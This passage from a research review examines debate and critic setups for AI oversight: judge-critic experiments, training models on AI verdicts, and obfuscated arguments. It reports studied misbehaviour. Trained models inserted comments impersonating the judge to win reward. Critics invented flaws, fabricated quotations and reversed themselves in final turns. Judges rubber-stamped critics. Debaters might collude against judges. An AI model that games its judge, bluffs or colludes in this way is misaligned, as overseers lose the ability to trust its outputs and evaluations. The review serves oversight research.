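The larger gpt-oss model was a worse classifier than the judge it was supposed to help, so the judge had little to gain even from considering its input carefully.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two, so no pair combined a superior critic with a judge that didn't check, or a diligent judge with a critic that had nothing to add. The fall in checking is striking, but the first condition alone could explain the results. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis rather than a law because they have only five pairs.

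The checking rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus labelled the judges' explanations, including those from its own model family, and no human had tested the reliability of its labels. The rates cover only correct verdicts. Still, a fall from 82% to 31% is too large to come from small inconsistencies in the labelling.

### Checking or copying

The successful judges may not have checked the critic's objections. The last column of the error table shows that after reading a critique, each judge made errors at almost the same rate as its critic, as it would if it had copied the critic's verdict. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues suggest that the judges were probably "rubber stamping", even though they were instructed to verify the solution themselves.

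They also found that the judges' recall, a measure of how often a judge labelled answers correctly, was lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right. It fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for Qwen3.5-35B and from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss-20B, which checked much less. Some of the fall is natural, since the questions a critic gets wrong tend to be harder. But there is no sign that Qwen3.5-35B, the judge that checked most, was better protected from its critic's mistakes.

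Judges can check often and still tend to follow the critic. The critics erred mostly by missing flaws rather than inventing them. When a critic wrongly agrees with the proposer, the judge has no objection to test and must find the flaw unaided. The judge may still trace some code, but usually the wrong part. In 35–70% of the cases where judges accepted faulty programs, they had run only test cases that the proposer or critic supplied.

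Critics invented flaws mainly in code, where they wrongly objected to a correct program in 3–11% of all rounds, compared with less than 2% for logic. In one case, a critic traced a correct program but left out a line that updated a counter, so its trace ended in the wrong answer. A judge that can't run the program has to repeat the whole trace to notice the omission. Letting the judge run code would probably help more here than telling it to be careful.

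A judge that copies a better critic produces better verdicts, but it adds no protection of its own, so the quality of oversight depends entirely on the critic being competent and honest.

### Rebuttals and second consultants

Full debate gave the judge two more rounds of speeches after the opening critique, but they had almost no effect. In the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94–99% of the time. With Qwen3-4B as judge, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but macro-F1 did not improve.

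One reason may be that neither side could change its position during a debate. When the critic left the counter update out of its trace, the proposer pointed to the missing line, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace. A debater that cannot concede has little reason to accept a correction, and repeating the claim gives the judge little new information.

The rebuttals also roughly doubled the cost with the Claude models, from $0.76 per puzzle for a single critique and verdict to about $1.55 for a full debate. One critique seems the better choice for a developer who only wants a verdict.

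Debate could also have outperformed consultancy only because it used more computation. To test this on code, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants, each defending its own answer without seeing the other's. With the larger Qwen models, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, but the change was not significant and the score remained far below debate's 0.833. With the smaller models, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638. Adding a second advocate therefore did not replace the critic. They did not run this comparison on logic puzzles.

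*VeRA* (2026), a paper on producing verified reasoning problems, compared a single GPT-5.2 judge with a debate system on 195 candidate answers. Debate reduced the average number of wrong answers accepted per run from 24.7 to 3.0, and the average number of correct answers rejected from 27.7 to 21.0. But it used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, so the improvement can't be credited to argument alone. Some of the remaining false rejections came from incorrect objections, and others from correct solutions that were too hard to check. A judge must therefore be able to confirm difficult arguments as well as spot bad ones.

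### Prompts, stronger judges and mathematics

The size of debate's advantage also depended on the judge's instructions. In the main experiment, judges were told to trace an example themselves, distrust the proposer's defence and demand a specific failing input before rejecting a program. In some transcripts, these instructions seemed to encourage Qwen3.5-35B to invent bugs. It once rejected a correct program that both debaters had approved, citing an error that the preceding line of code explicitly prevented.

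Elasky and colleagues therefore repeated the judging with a simpler prompt. Consultancy improved by 8.2 points and debate by 1.4, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. About half of the original advantage had come from instructions that handicapped consultancy, the baseline. The model gpt-oss-20B did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because it more often gave verdicts in an unreadable format. Telling a judge to be sceptical is not a reliable way to make it check the critic's objection.

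Replacing the judge made an even larger difference, since a critic adds less when the judge can already do the critic's job. When Qwen3.5-122B judged debates between copies of itself, its macro-F1 with the answer alone was 0.801, compared with 0.661 for the smaller judge. With debate, the two judges scored almost the same. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank to 3.3 points, and to a non-significant 1.9 with the simpler prompt.

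The June update added 2,204 results on olympiad mathematics across three pairs. It reports that debate helped in five of the eight combinations of models and tasks, but the maths scores show why the choice of baseline matters.

| Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
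| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In all three pairs, consultancy was worse than showing the judge the answer alone. The gpt-oss pair counts as a success because debate beat consultancy, but the judge did just as well with the answer alone. Only the larger Qwen pair did better with a critic than with the answer alone. A developer deciding whether to pay for a critic should compare it with the answer-only format, which is also the cheapest.

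Mathematics is also a poor test of critics because the benchmark checks only the final number. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right number through nonsensical steps. If a critic correctly attacks such a step, the judge may reject an answer that the benchmark counts as right. Elasky and colleagues had left mathematics out of the May study for this reason, so the new mathematics results deserve less weight than those on code and logic.

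### The earlier negative results

In February, Elasky and Nakasako had found that debate usually did worse than consultancy. The switch from accuracy to macro-F1 does not explain the difference between the February and May results, because the three successful pairs in May also gained 8 to 11 points in plain accuracy. The move away from dual-proposer debate does not explain it either, since proposer-critic debate had also mostly lost in February. Faulty tests probably distorted the February results on code, but not those on logic puzzles.

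The most plausible remaining explanation is that the February models were too weak. When Qwen3-4B was the judge, debate did not significantly outperform consultancy in either study. For the GPT-5 models used in February, this explanation assumes that the critic had no advantage over the judge or that the judge failed to use that advantage. This is fairly likely, given how easily the judge accepted wrong answers, but the published results don't establish it.

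### A test before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small sample of the intended work before relying on debate. Suppose a developer has 200 programs, 140 known to be correct and 60 known to be faulty. The judge classifies each one from the program alone, and the critic separately agrees or disagrees with each.

| | Judge alone | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted, of 140 | 126 | 126 |
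| Faulty programs rejected, of 60 | 24 | 45 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The critic passes the first test. With 60 faulty programs, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is about 63% to 84%, well above the judge's 29% to 53%. A sample this small could not reliably show a difference of a few points.

Next, the judge sees the critiques, which include 45 valid objections and 14 mistaken ones. The table shows three ways the judge might respond, assuming in the last row that it accepts every program the critic approves.

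| Judge's response | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the critic | 36 | 14 | 0.66 |
| Copies the critic | 15 | 14 | 0.83 |
| Checks, and upholds 40 valid and 4 mistaken objections | 20 | 4 | 0.84 |

The overall score shows when a judge ignores the critic, but it barely distinguishes a judge that copies the critic from one that checks the objection. Elasky and colleagues suggest reading the transcripts to see whether the judge verifies claims. This helps, but a judge can produce a convincing table of checks that it never carried out, as gpt-oss-20B did. A more direct test is to add objections that the developer knows are false and count how many the judge upholds. A judge that upholds nearly all of them is copying the critic, even if its explanations look thorough.

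People need a similar test because they make mistakes even when they do check. In the model from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also makes a true claim more likely to fail. If a person does each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim may pass ten checks only about 60% of the time. One well-chosen objection therefore helps a human judge more than a long list does.

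### Letting the debaters settle the dispute

Another approach is to narrow the judge's task beforehand. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two AI consultants that have independently reached different answers. At each turn, both look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. For example, they might disagree about a chemical yield because one assumes that the reaction goes to completion. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker AI model gives the verdict.

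The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level or above, on which exactly one consultant was right at the start. The table shows average accuracy across two pairs of consultants and two judges.

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed answers | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

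Debate did no better than tossing a coin between the two answers. Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judges and question sets, but on average it did no better than always choosing the better consultant in each pair, which would have scored 64.6%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, disagreement resolution also did slightly worse than letting them present their cases separately (56.5% compared with 59.3%).

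The results provide little evidence about whether weak judges can check a crux, because the judges almost never had to. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. Jiang and colleagues report how often the judge accepted the agreed answer only for GPT-4o-mini, which did so in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy depended on which consultant changed its answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves, from wrong to right in 50% of moves and from right to wrong in 36%.

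When both consultants settle on the wrong answer, the judge loses the warning their disagreement had provided. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". They also assume that the consultants are honest, and they exclude questions that both initially get wrong. The method may help combine the opinions of trustworthy models, but the experiment does not show that it helps a judge catch untrustworthy ones.

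With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points for stronger ones. The stronger judges could apparently get useful information from an unresolved argument.

### When the judge falls further behind

How well oversight works as this gap widens is the subject of Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a contest and rated AI models with Elo scores, as in chess. The chance that the overseer wins is

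1 / (1 + 10^((system's score − overseer's score) / 400))

An overseer wins half the time when its score equals its opponent's and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. These scores apply to a particular contest. A separate score measures general ability, and the researchers estimated how skill in each contest rises with it.

They then estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points ahead in general ability, allowing for intermediate models that each supervise the next. It was 13.5% in a game of hidden identities, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, 9.4% in a simulated escape attempt and 51.7% for debate. The debate result is only 1.7 points better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random players almost never win the other three contests, so it is misleading for Elasky and colleagues to cite debate's success rate as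 the highest of the four.

More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability, while debaters' success at misleading them stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues attribute this lack of change to the two debaters opposing each other, so that their improvements cancel out. They found a similar pattern on two further sets of questions but not on a fourth, where judges hardly improved either.

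The judge's ability mattered much less in Elasky and colleagues' debates, where upgrading the judge left the score nearly unchanged, probably because of the difference in format. In a two-answer debate, equally capable debaters recommend opposite verdicts, so the judge has no expert opinion to copy and must evaluate the arguments. A critic that is free to agree gives the judge an opinion as well as an argument, which helps a weak judge more but also makes the judge more dependent on the critic's honesty. Assigning opposite sides does not completely remove this problem, since Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

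## What each structure rewards when models are trained on the verdict

A developer can also use the judge's verdict as a training signal by rewarding the proposer whenever the judge accepts its answer. The proposer and critic then adapt to the judge, including its mistakes. This can lead to judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses rather than by being right.

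Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that a developer would probably deploy the trained model to give answers without a debate. The quality of its answers then matters more than the quality of the verdicts, so a judge that makes many mistakes may still be good enough for training if it usually scores right answers higher than wrong ones.

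### The reward with a critic

Let J(a, c) be the score, from 0 to 1, that the judge gives answer a after reading critique c. The proposer receives J(a, c) and the critic receives 1 − J(a, c), so the critic gains whatever the proposer loses. If both play perfectly, the proposer picks the answer that best survives the worst critique:

max over a of min over c of J(a, c)

The table gives invented scores for two of the programs that are meant to find the largest number in a list. The faulty one starts from 0, and the correct one starts from the first number in the list.

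| What the critic does | Faulty program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gives a valid counterexample | 0.1 | (none exists) |
| Invents a flaw, and the judge checks it | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Invents a flaw, and the judge believes it | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the judge checks objections, the worst critique leaves the faulty program with 0.1 and the correct one with 0.8, so the proposer does best by writing the correct program. If the judge believes invented flaws, both programs end up with 0.05 and the proposer gains nothing by being right. With a perfect critic, then, the structure rewards correct answers only when

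min over c of J(right answer, c) > min over c of J(wrong answer, c)

Even with the careful judge, a critic whose reward is 1 − J(a, c) has a direct incentive to invent flaws. When the program is correct, the critic gets 0.1 for agreeing and 0.2 for inventing a flaw. CriticGPT, by contrast, invented flaws as a side effect of being thorough.

Invented flaws don't always spoil the proposer's training, though. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the ones that score above average. Wells and colleagues used this rule:

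advantage of an answer = its reward − the average reward of its group

Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and two wrong ones score 0.3. Relative to the mean of 0.6, the right answers have an advantage of +0.3 and the wrong ones −0.3. If harsh critiques lower every score by 0.2, the mean also falls by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. Invented flaws harm the proposer's training when they narrow the gap between right and wrong answers.

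### The reward with two proposers

With two proposers, let P(a₁, a₂) be the chance that the judge prefers the first answer to the second. The first proposer receives P(a₁, a₂) and the second receives 1 − P(a₁, a₂). Training therefore rewards each proposer for giving an answer that the judge prefers to the other's, and neither reward depends directly on whether the answer is right. A program that starts from −1,000 would beat one that starts from 0 and receive the full reward, although both are wrong. If both programs are correct, one still loses.

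An ideal judge would avoid this problem. Suppose the judge always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, and splits the reward equally when both are right or both are wrong. If the rival is right with probability p, a right answer earns p/2 + (1 − p) on average and a wrong one earns (1 − p)/2. The difference is always one half, so the incentive to be right doesn't depend on how good the rival is.

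Real judges are unlikely to split the reward so evenly, because two answers nearly always differ in something, such as length or tone. Exactly one of the two programs was correct in only about 4% of Elasky and Nakasako's programming rounds. In the other 96%, a judge forced to choose would have based the reward on something other than correctness, though that share would probably be lower if two different models wrote the programs.

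In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried a simple version of this reward by showing an AI judge two solutions to the same maths problem and rewarding the one the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time, although they had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool. The test was preliminary, and it did not test debate because nobody argued for either solution.

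Wells and colleagues chose not to start with two proposers for a different reason. When both debaters could choose their answers, they often produced essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about irrelevant details. Assigning them different answers would have prevented this, but then training could have improved only their arguments, not their choice of answer. So the main training experiments all used one answer and a critic, and there is little direct evidence on how training affects dual-proposer debate.

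### Why longer exchanges might settle harder questions

When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they had a mathematical reason to expect that it could extend a judge's reach. The formula for a critic covers one answer and one objection. A rebuttal r adds another step:

max over a of min over c of max over r of J(a, c, r)

Each extra turn lets the judge rule on a more complicated kind of claim, for example that some answer has a good reply to every possible objection. Questions about board games have this form. Suppose a game lasts 20 moves, with ten options at each move, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. There are 10²⁰ possible games, far too many for the judge to examine. But two debaters, one arguing yes and the other no, can play a single game, and the judge only has to look at the final position. If both play perfectly, the debater who is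 right will win.

The judge in this argument works in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the 2018 result that, with optimal play, debate in front of such a judge can answer any question in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

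Assuming optimal play is demanding because finding the best move may be infeasible. Later work on "doubly efficient" debate describes protocols in which both the debaters and the judge need only polynomial time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how many bits of the transcript the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and concludes that even complex tasks may need very little human judgement. But these results concern how much a judge has to read, and a person might still misunderstand the few lines that matter.

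The theory doesn't favour a rival answer over a critique. The two are almost the same on a yes-or-no question, and how hard a question the judge can decide depends on the number of turns.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

The board game works well for debate because a perfect player always knows which move to attack. In other arguments, the critic may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the false step. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) credit Barnes with identifying this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020.

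Suppose a proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The proposer splits the claim into 1,000 subclaims, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. Exactly one subclaim is false. The critic can run a standard test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and finding one could take an impractical amount of computing. If the critic picks a subclaim at random, it will challenge a true one 999 times in 1,000, and the judge will see a failed objection.

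In this case, the critic could also tell the judge to run the test. But many questions have no such test. A long argument about the safety of a new AI system might have hundreds of plausible steps, and a critic who doubts the conclusion might be unable to say which step is wrong. A rival answer wouldn't necessarily help, because the judge might find the argument for it just as hard to check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a different role for the opponent. As Guan and Hou describe the method, it has four steps:

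1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken.
4. The process repeats with that subclaim until it reaches one simple enough to check directly.

The estimator can give each of the 1,000 subclaims a probability of 99.9% without locating the flaw. Even if the prover knows where the factor is, it can gain almost nothing by picking a true subclaim, because the estimator was off by only 0.1 percentage points.

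At 99.9% each, the subclaims also do little to support the conclusion. If they were independent, the chance of all 1,000 being true would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The method therefore requires a stable argument, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities don't greatly change the conclusion. This rules out the dishonest argument that the number is prime, but also an honest argument of the same form about a number that really is prime. The honest prover has to find a stable argument instead, and some true claims may not have one.

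The estimator resembles a critic more than a rival proposer, since it assesses an answer without supplying another. But because it has to give every step a probability, it can't win with a vague objection.

Guan and Hou trained this structure on questions about long stories, using small open models that started from Llama 3.2 1B. Stronger AI models checked the final subclaims. The estimator's loss on each subclaim was (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave and y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, so it did best by giving its honest estimate. Even so, either the prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or the exchange became uninformative. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain this, because training doesn't reliably find the strategies that the theory assumes. Their concern is fair, but a model with a billion parameters may be unable to split a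 difficult claim sensibly at all. In runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. The result is therefore weak evidence of how capable models would behave.

### A test with best-of-N

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested debate in 2026 using best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for training. Elasky and Nakasako had used best-of-4 sampling to improve speeches about a fixed answer, but Arcadia used best-of-N to choose the answer itself. Each debate had one answer and a critic, sometimes with a rebuttal, and AI models were the judges.

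For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange by answering "yes" or "no", and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. They could then calculate which solution a proposer would end up with under more or less pressure to win. If the N solutions are ranked from worst to best by score, the chance that best-of-n picks the one at rank r is

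(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The researchers selected critiques the same way, but favoured those that left the solution with a low score. This let them vary the pressure on each side separately.

On programming problems with only a judge present, more pressure on the proposer made it win more often but lowered its accuracy. With a critic added, more pressure improved accuracy, and a rebuttal improved it further. On ARC-AGI puzzles, selecting for the judge's approval alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and a critic and rebuttal also helped. On formal proofs in Lean, a critic helped but a rebuttal hurt.

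On the programming problems and puzzles, debate beat a proposer with a larger thinking budget, so its gains there did not come only from using more computation. On the Lean proofs, the larger thinking budget worked better than debate.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy in any of the three domains. An ordinary critic was enough, even though it was told never to concede that a solution was correct. This fits the point about advantages, because a critic that attacks every answer can still help if it lowers the scores of wrong answers more than those of correct ones.

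A critique can score higher without better reasoning, as one programming example shows. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a branching path. For three points in a row, starting from the middle, the formula gives 6. The correct answer is 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. A weak critique miscalculated the answer as 6 and concluded that the formula matched by accident, leaving the solution with a score of 0.59. A critique that the researchers present as a successful counterexample put the answer at 4 and brought the score down to 0. It was right that the formula failed, but the judge accepted it even though its own number was also wrong.

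In a follow-up posted under the study, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Collecting several critiques may therefore be more useful than searching for the strongest one.

The main experiment covered only 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 usually got them wrong but sometimes got them right. A second set of 30 randomly selected questions gave similar results. The debaters cost roughly $500 per question, but the method avoids a training run on a frontier model. The debaters could not reason privately before writing, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one.

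Best-of-N also treats each question separately. It can't show whether a proposer would learn a trick that fools the judge on every question.

### What happened in training

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did find such a trick when they trained a model against an AI judge. Their structure was again one answer and a critic. A single model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash learned both roles by solving competition maths problems and criticising the solutions. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. It scored each exchange eight times, and the average was the proposer's reward. A comparison run had no critic.

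Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as it increasingly accepted the model's steps without checking them. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) likewise found that training on AI verdicts without reference answers made answers more convincing but no more correct.

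With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept roughly their initial reliability for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic raised accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers (77.3%). The gain is modest, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the accuracy lasted, since a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

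However, the lasting accuracy may partly reflect slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. A model that learns more slowly would also take longer to learn how to fool the judge. But the critic probably did contribute, because slower learning would not obviously explain the higher peak, and the researchers found signs that both roles had stopped improving well before the end of training.

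Wells and colleagues also trained models in a setup with one answer and a critic, with less reassuring results. Qwen3-30B played both roles on maths problems, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. When the critic also had the last word, it learned to agree with the solution at first, then denounce it in its final turn. After about 50 training steps, the judge was rejecting many more correct solutions.

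The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway and exceeded that of a model trained on the judge alone. Training still rewards a proposer for being right if its right answers lose slightly less often than its wrong ones. But Wells and colleagues showed results from only one random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than the comparison prompts, so they advise against reading too much into debate's advantage.

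The two studies disagree less than they seem to. When Kenton and colleagues let their critic write freely, it also came to win on almost every problem, because its critiques grew longer and their length swayed the judge. The successful runs penalised critiques of more than 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues therefore think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. Adding an unrestricted critic changes who is likely to hack the judge, and it shifts the main danger from accepting wrong answers to rejecting correct ones.

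A rebuttal from the proposer helped a weaker judge but made no difference with the ordinary one. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting it to 50 words. The critic then bluffed, inventing quotations and claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and its accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a critic.

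They also told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training led it back to solving problems correctly despite the instruction, apparently because that was the easiest way to win. An instruction in a prompt is a mild test, though, and a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct.

The researchers could check the answers to all of these tasks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a coding agent should also write maintainable code, which no simple test can confirm. A critic might be more useful for judging maintainability, because the developer has no known answers to train on, but an invented flaw would also be harder to disprove.

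### Rewarding the critic for agreeing

Allowing a critic to agree is not enough to stop it from inventing flaws. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but still rewarded it for lowering the score. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A second prompt that asked only for the strongest evidence against the solution produced the same behaviour.

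The reward therefore has to change, but this is difficult. Suppose the critic earns 1 − J(a, c) when it objects and J(a, c) when it agrees. On a correct answer, agreeing might earn 0.95 and inventing a flaw only 0.2, so the critic agrees. But if the judge is easily convinced when the two systems agree, then on a wrong answer a valid objection might earn 0.8 and agreeing 0.9. The critic would then earn more by approving the mistake, and the proposer would benefit too. This reward encourages the critic to take whichever side the judge will believe more easily.

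A developer could instead reward the critic for being right, using problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues tried this while leaving the proposer unchanged. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from.

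Wells and colleagues suggest two other changes. The critic could receive a large penalty when the proposer shows that an objection is false, and both sides could make their final statements at the same time, so that neither has the last word. They had not yet tested either change. The penalty would also give the proposer a reason to dismiss valid objections, so the judge would still have to check who was right.

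Another option is not to train the critic, so that it can't learn to exploit the judge. Arcadia's results support this, but in Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, an unchanging critic did no better than the judge alone. The results may differ because a proposer in a full training run eventually learns to get past a critic that never changes, while best-of-N doesn't apply enough pressure to show this. Word limits have the best evidence so far, but they also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

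### Mistakes that every judge makes

None of these rewards protects against a judge who consistently gets certain arguments wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) represents the human judge as a source of answers that can contain random and systematic errors. Collecting several verdicts averages out the random errors but not the systematic ones.

Training on a judge's verdicts makes the judge's systematic errors more dangerous than their frequency suggests. Suppose a judge reliably misreads 1% of the arguments a debater could make. The judge would score 99% on a random sample of arguments, but a debater rewarded for winning could learn to make the misread arguments every time. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, uses this reasoning to argue that debaters can steer an argument towards a human judge's blind spots. His argument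 is theoretical.

Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that such weaknesses are easy to learn. When they trained a model on a fifth of the problems, its gains in mathematics carried over to new problems less well than its gains in persuading the judge. They suggest this is because an AI judge makes the same exploitable errors on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes a jury, which helps when the jurors' errors are fairly independent but can make verdicts less accurate when they share a bias. Carro and colleagues tested this with AI judges, giving each one a true or false belief about the topic beforehand. Panels of seven read a debate and then discussed it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a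 change that was not significant. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may have come from those rather than from the models. The debaters argued for assigned statements and had not trained against any panel, so it remains untested whether a mixed panel would be harder to hack.
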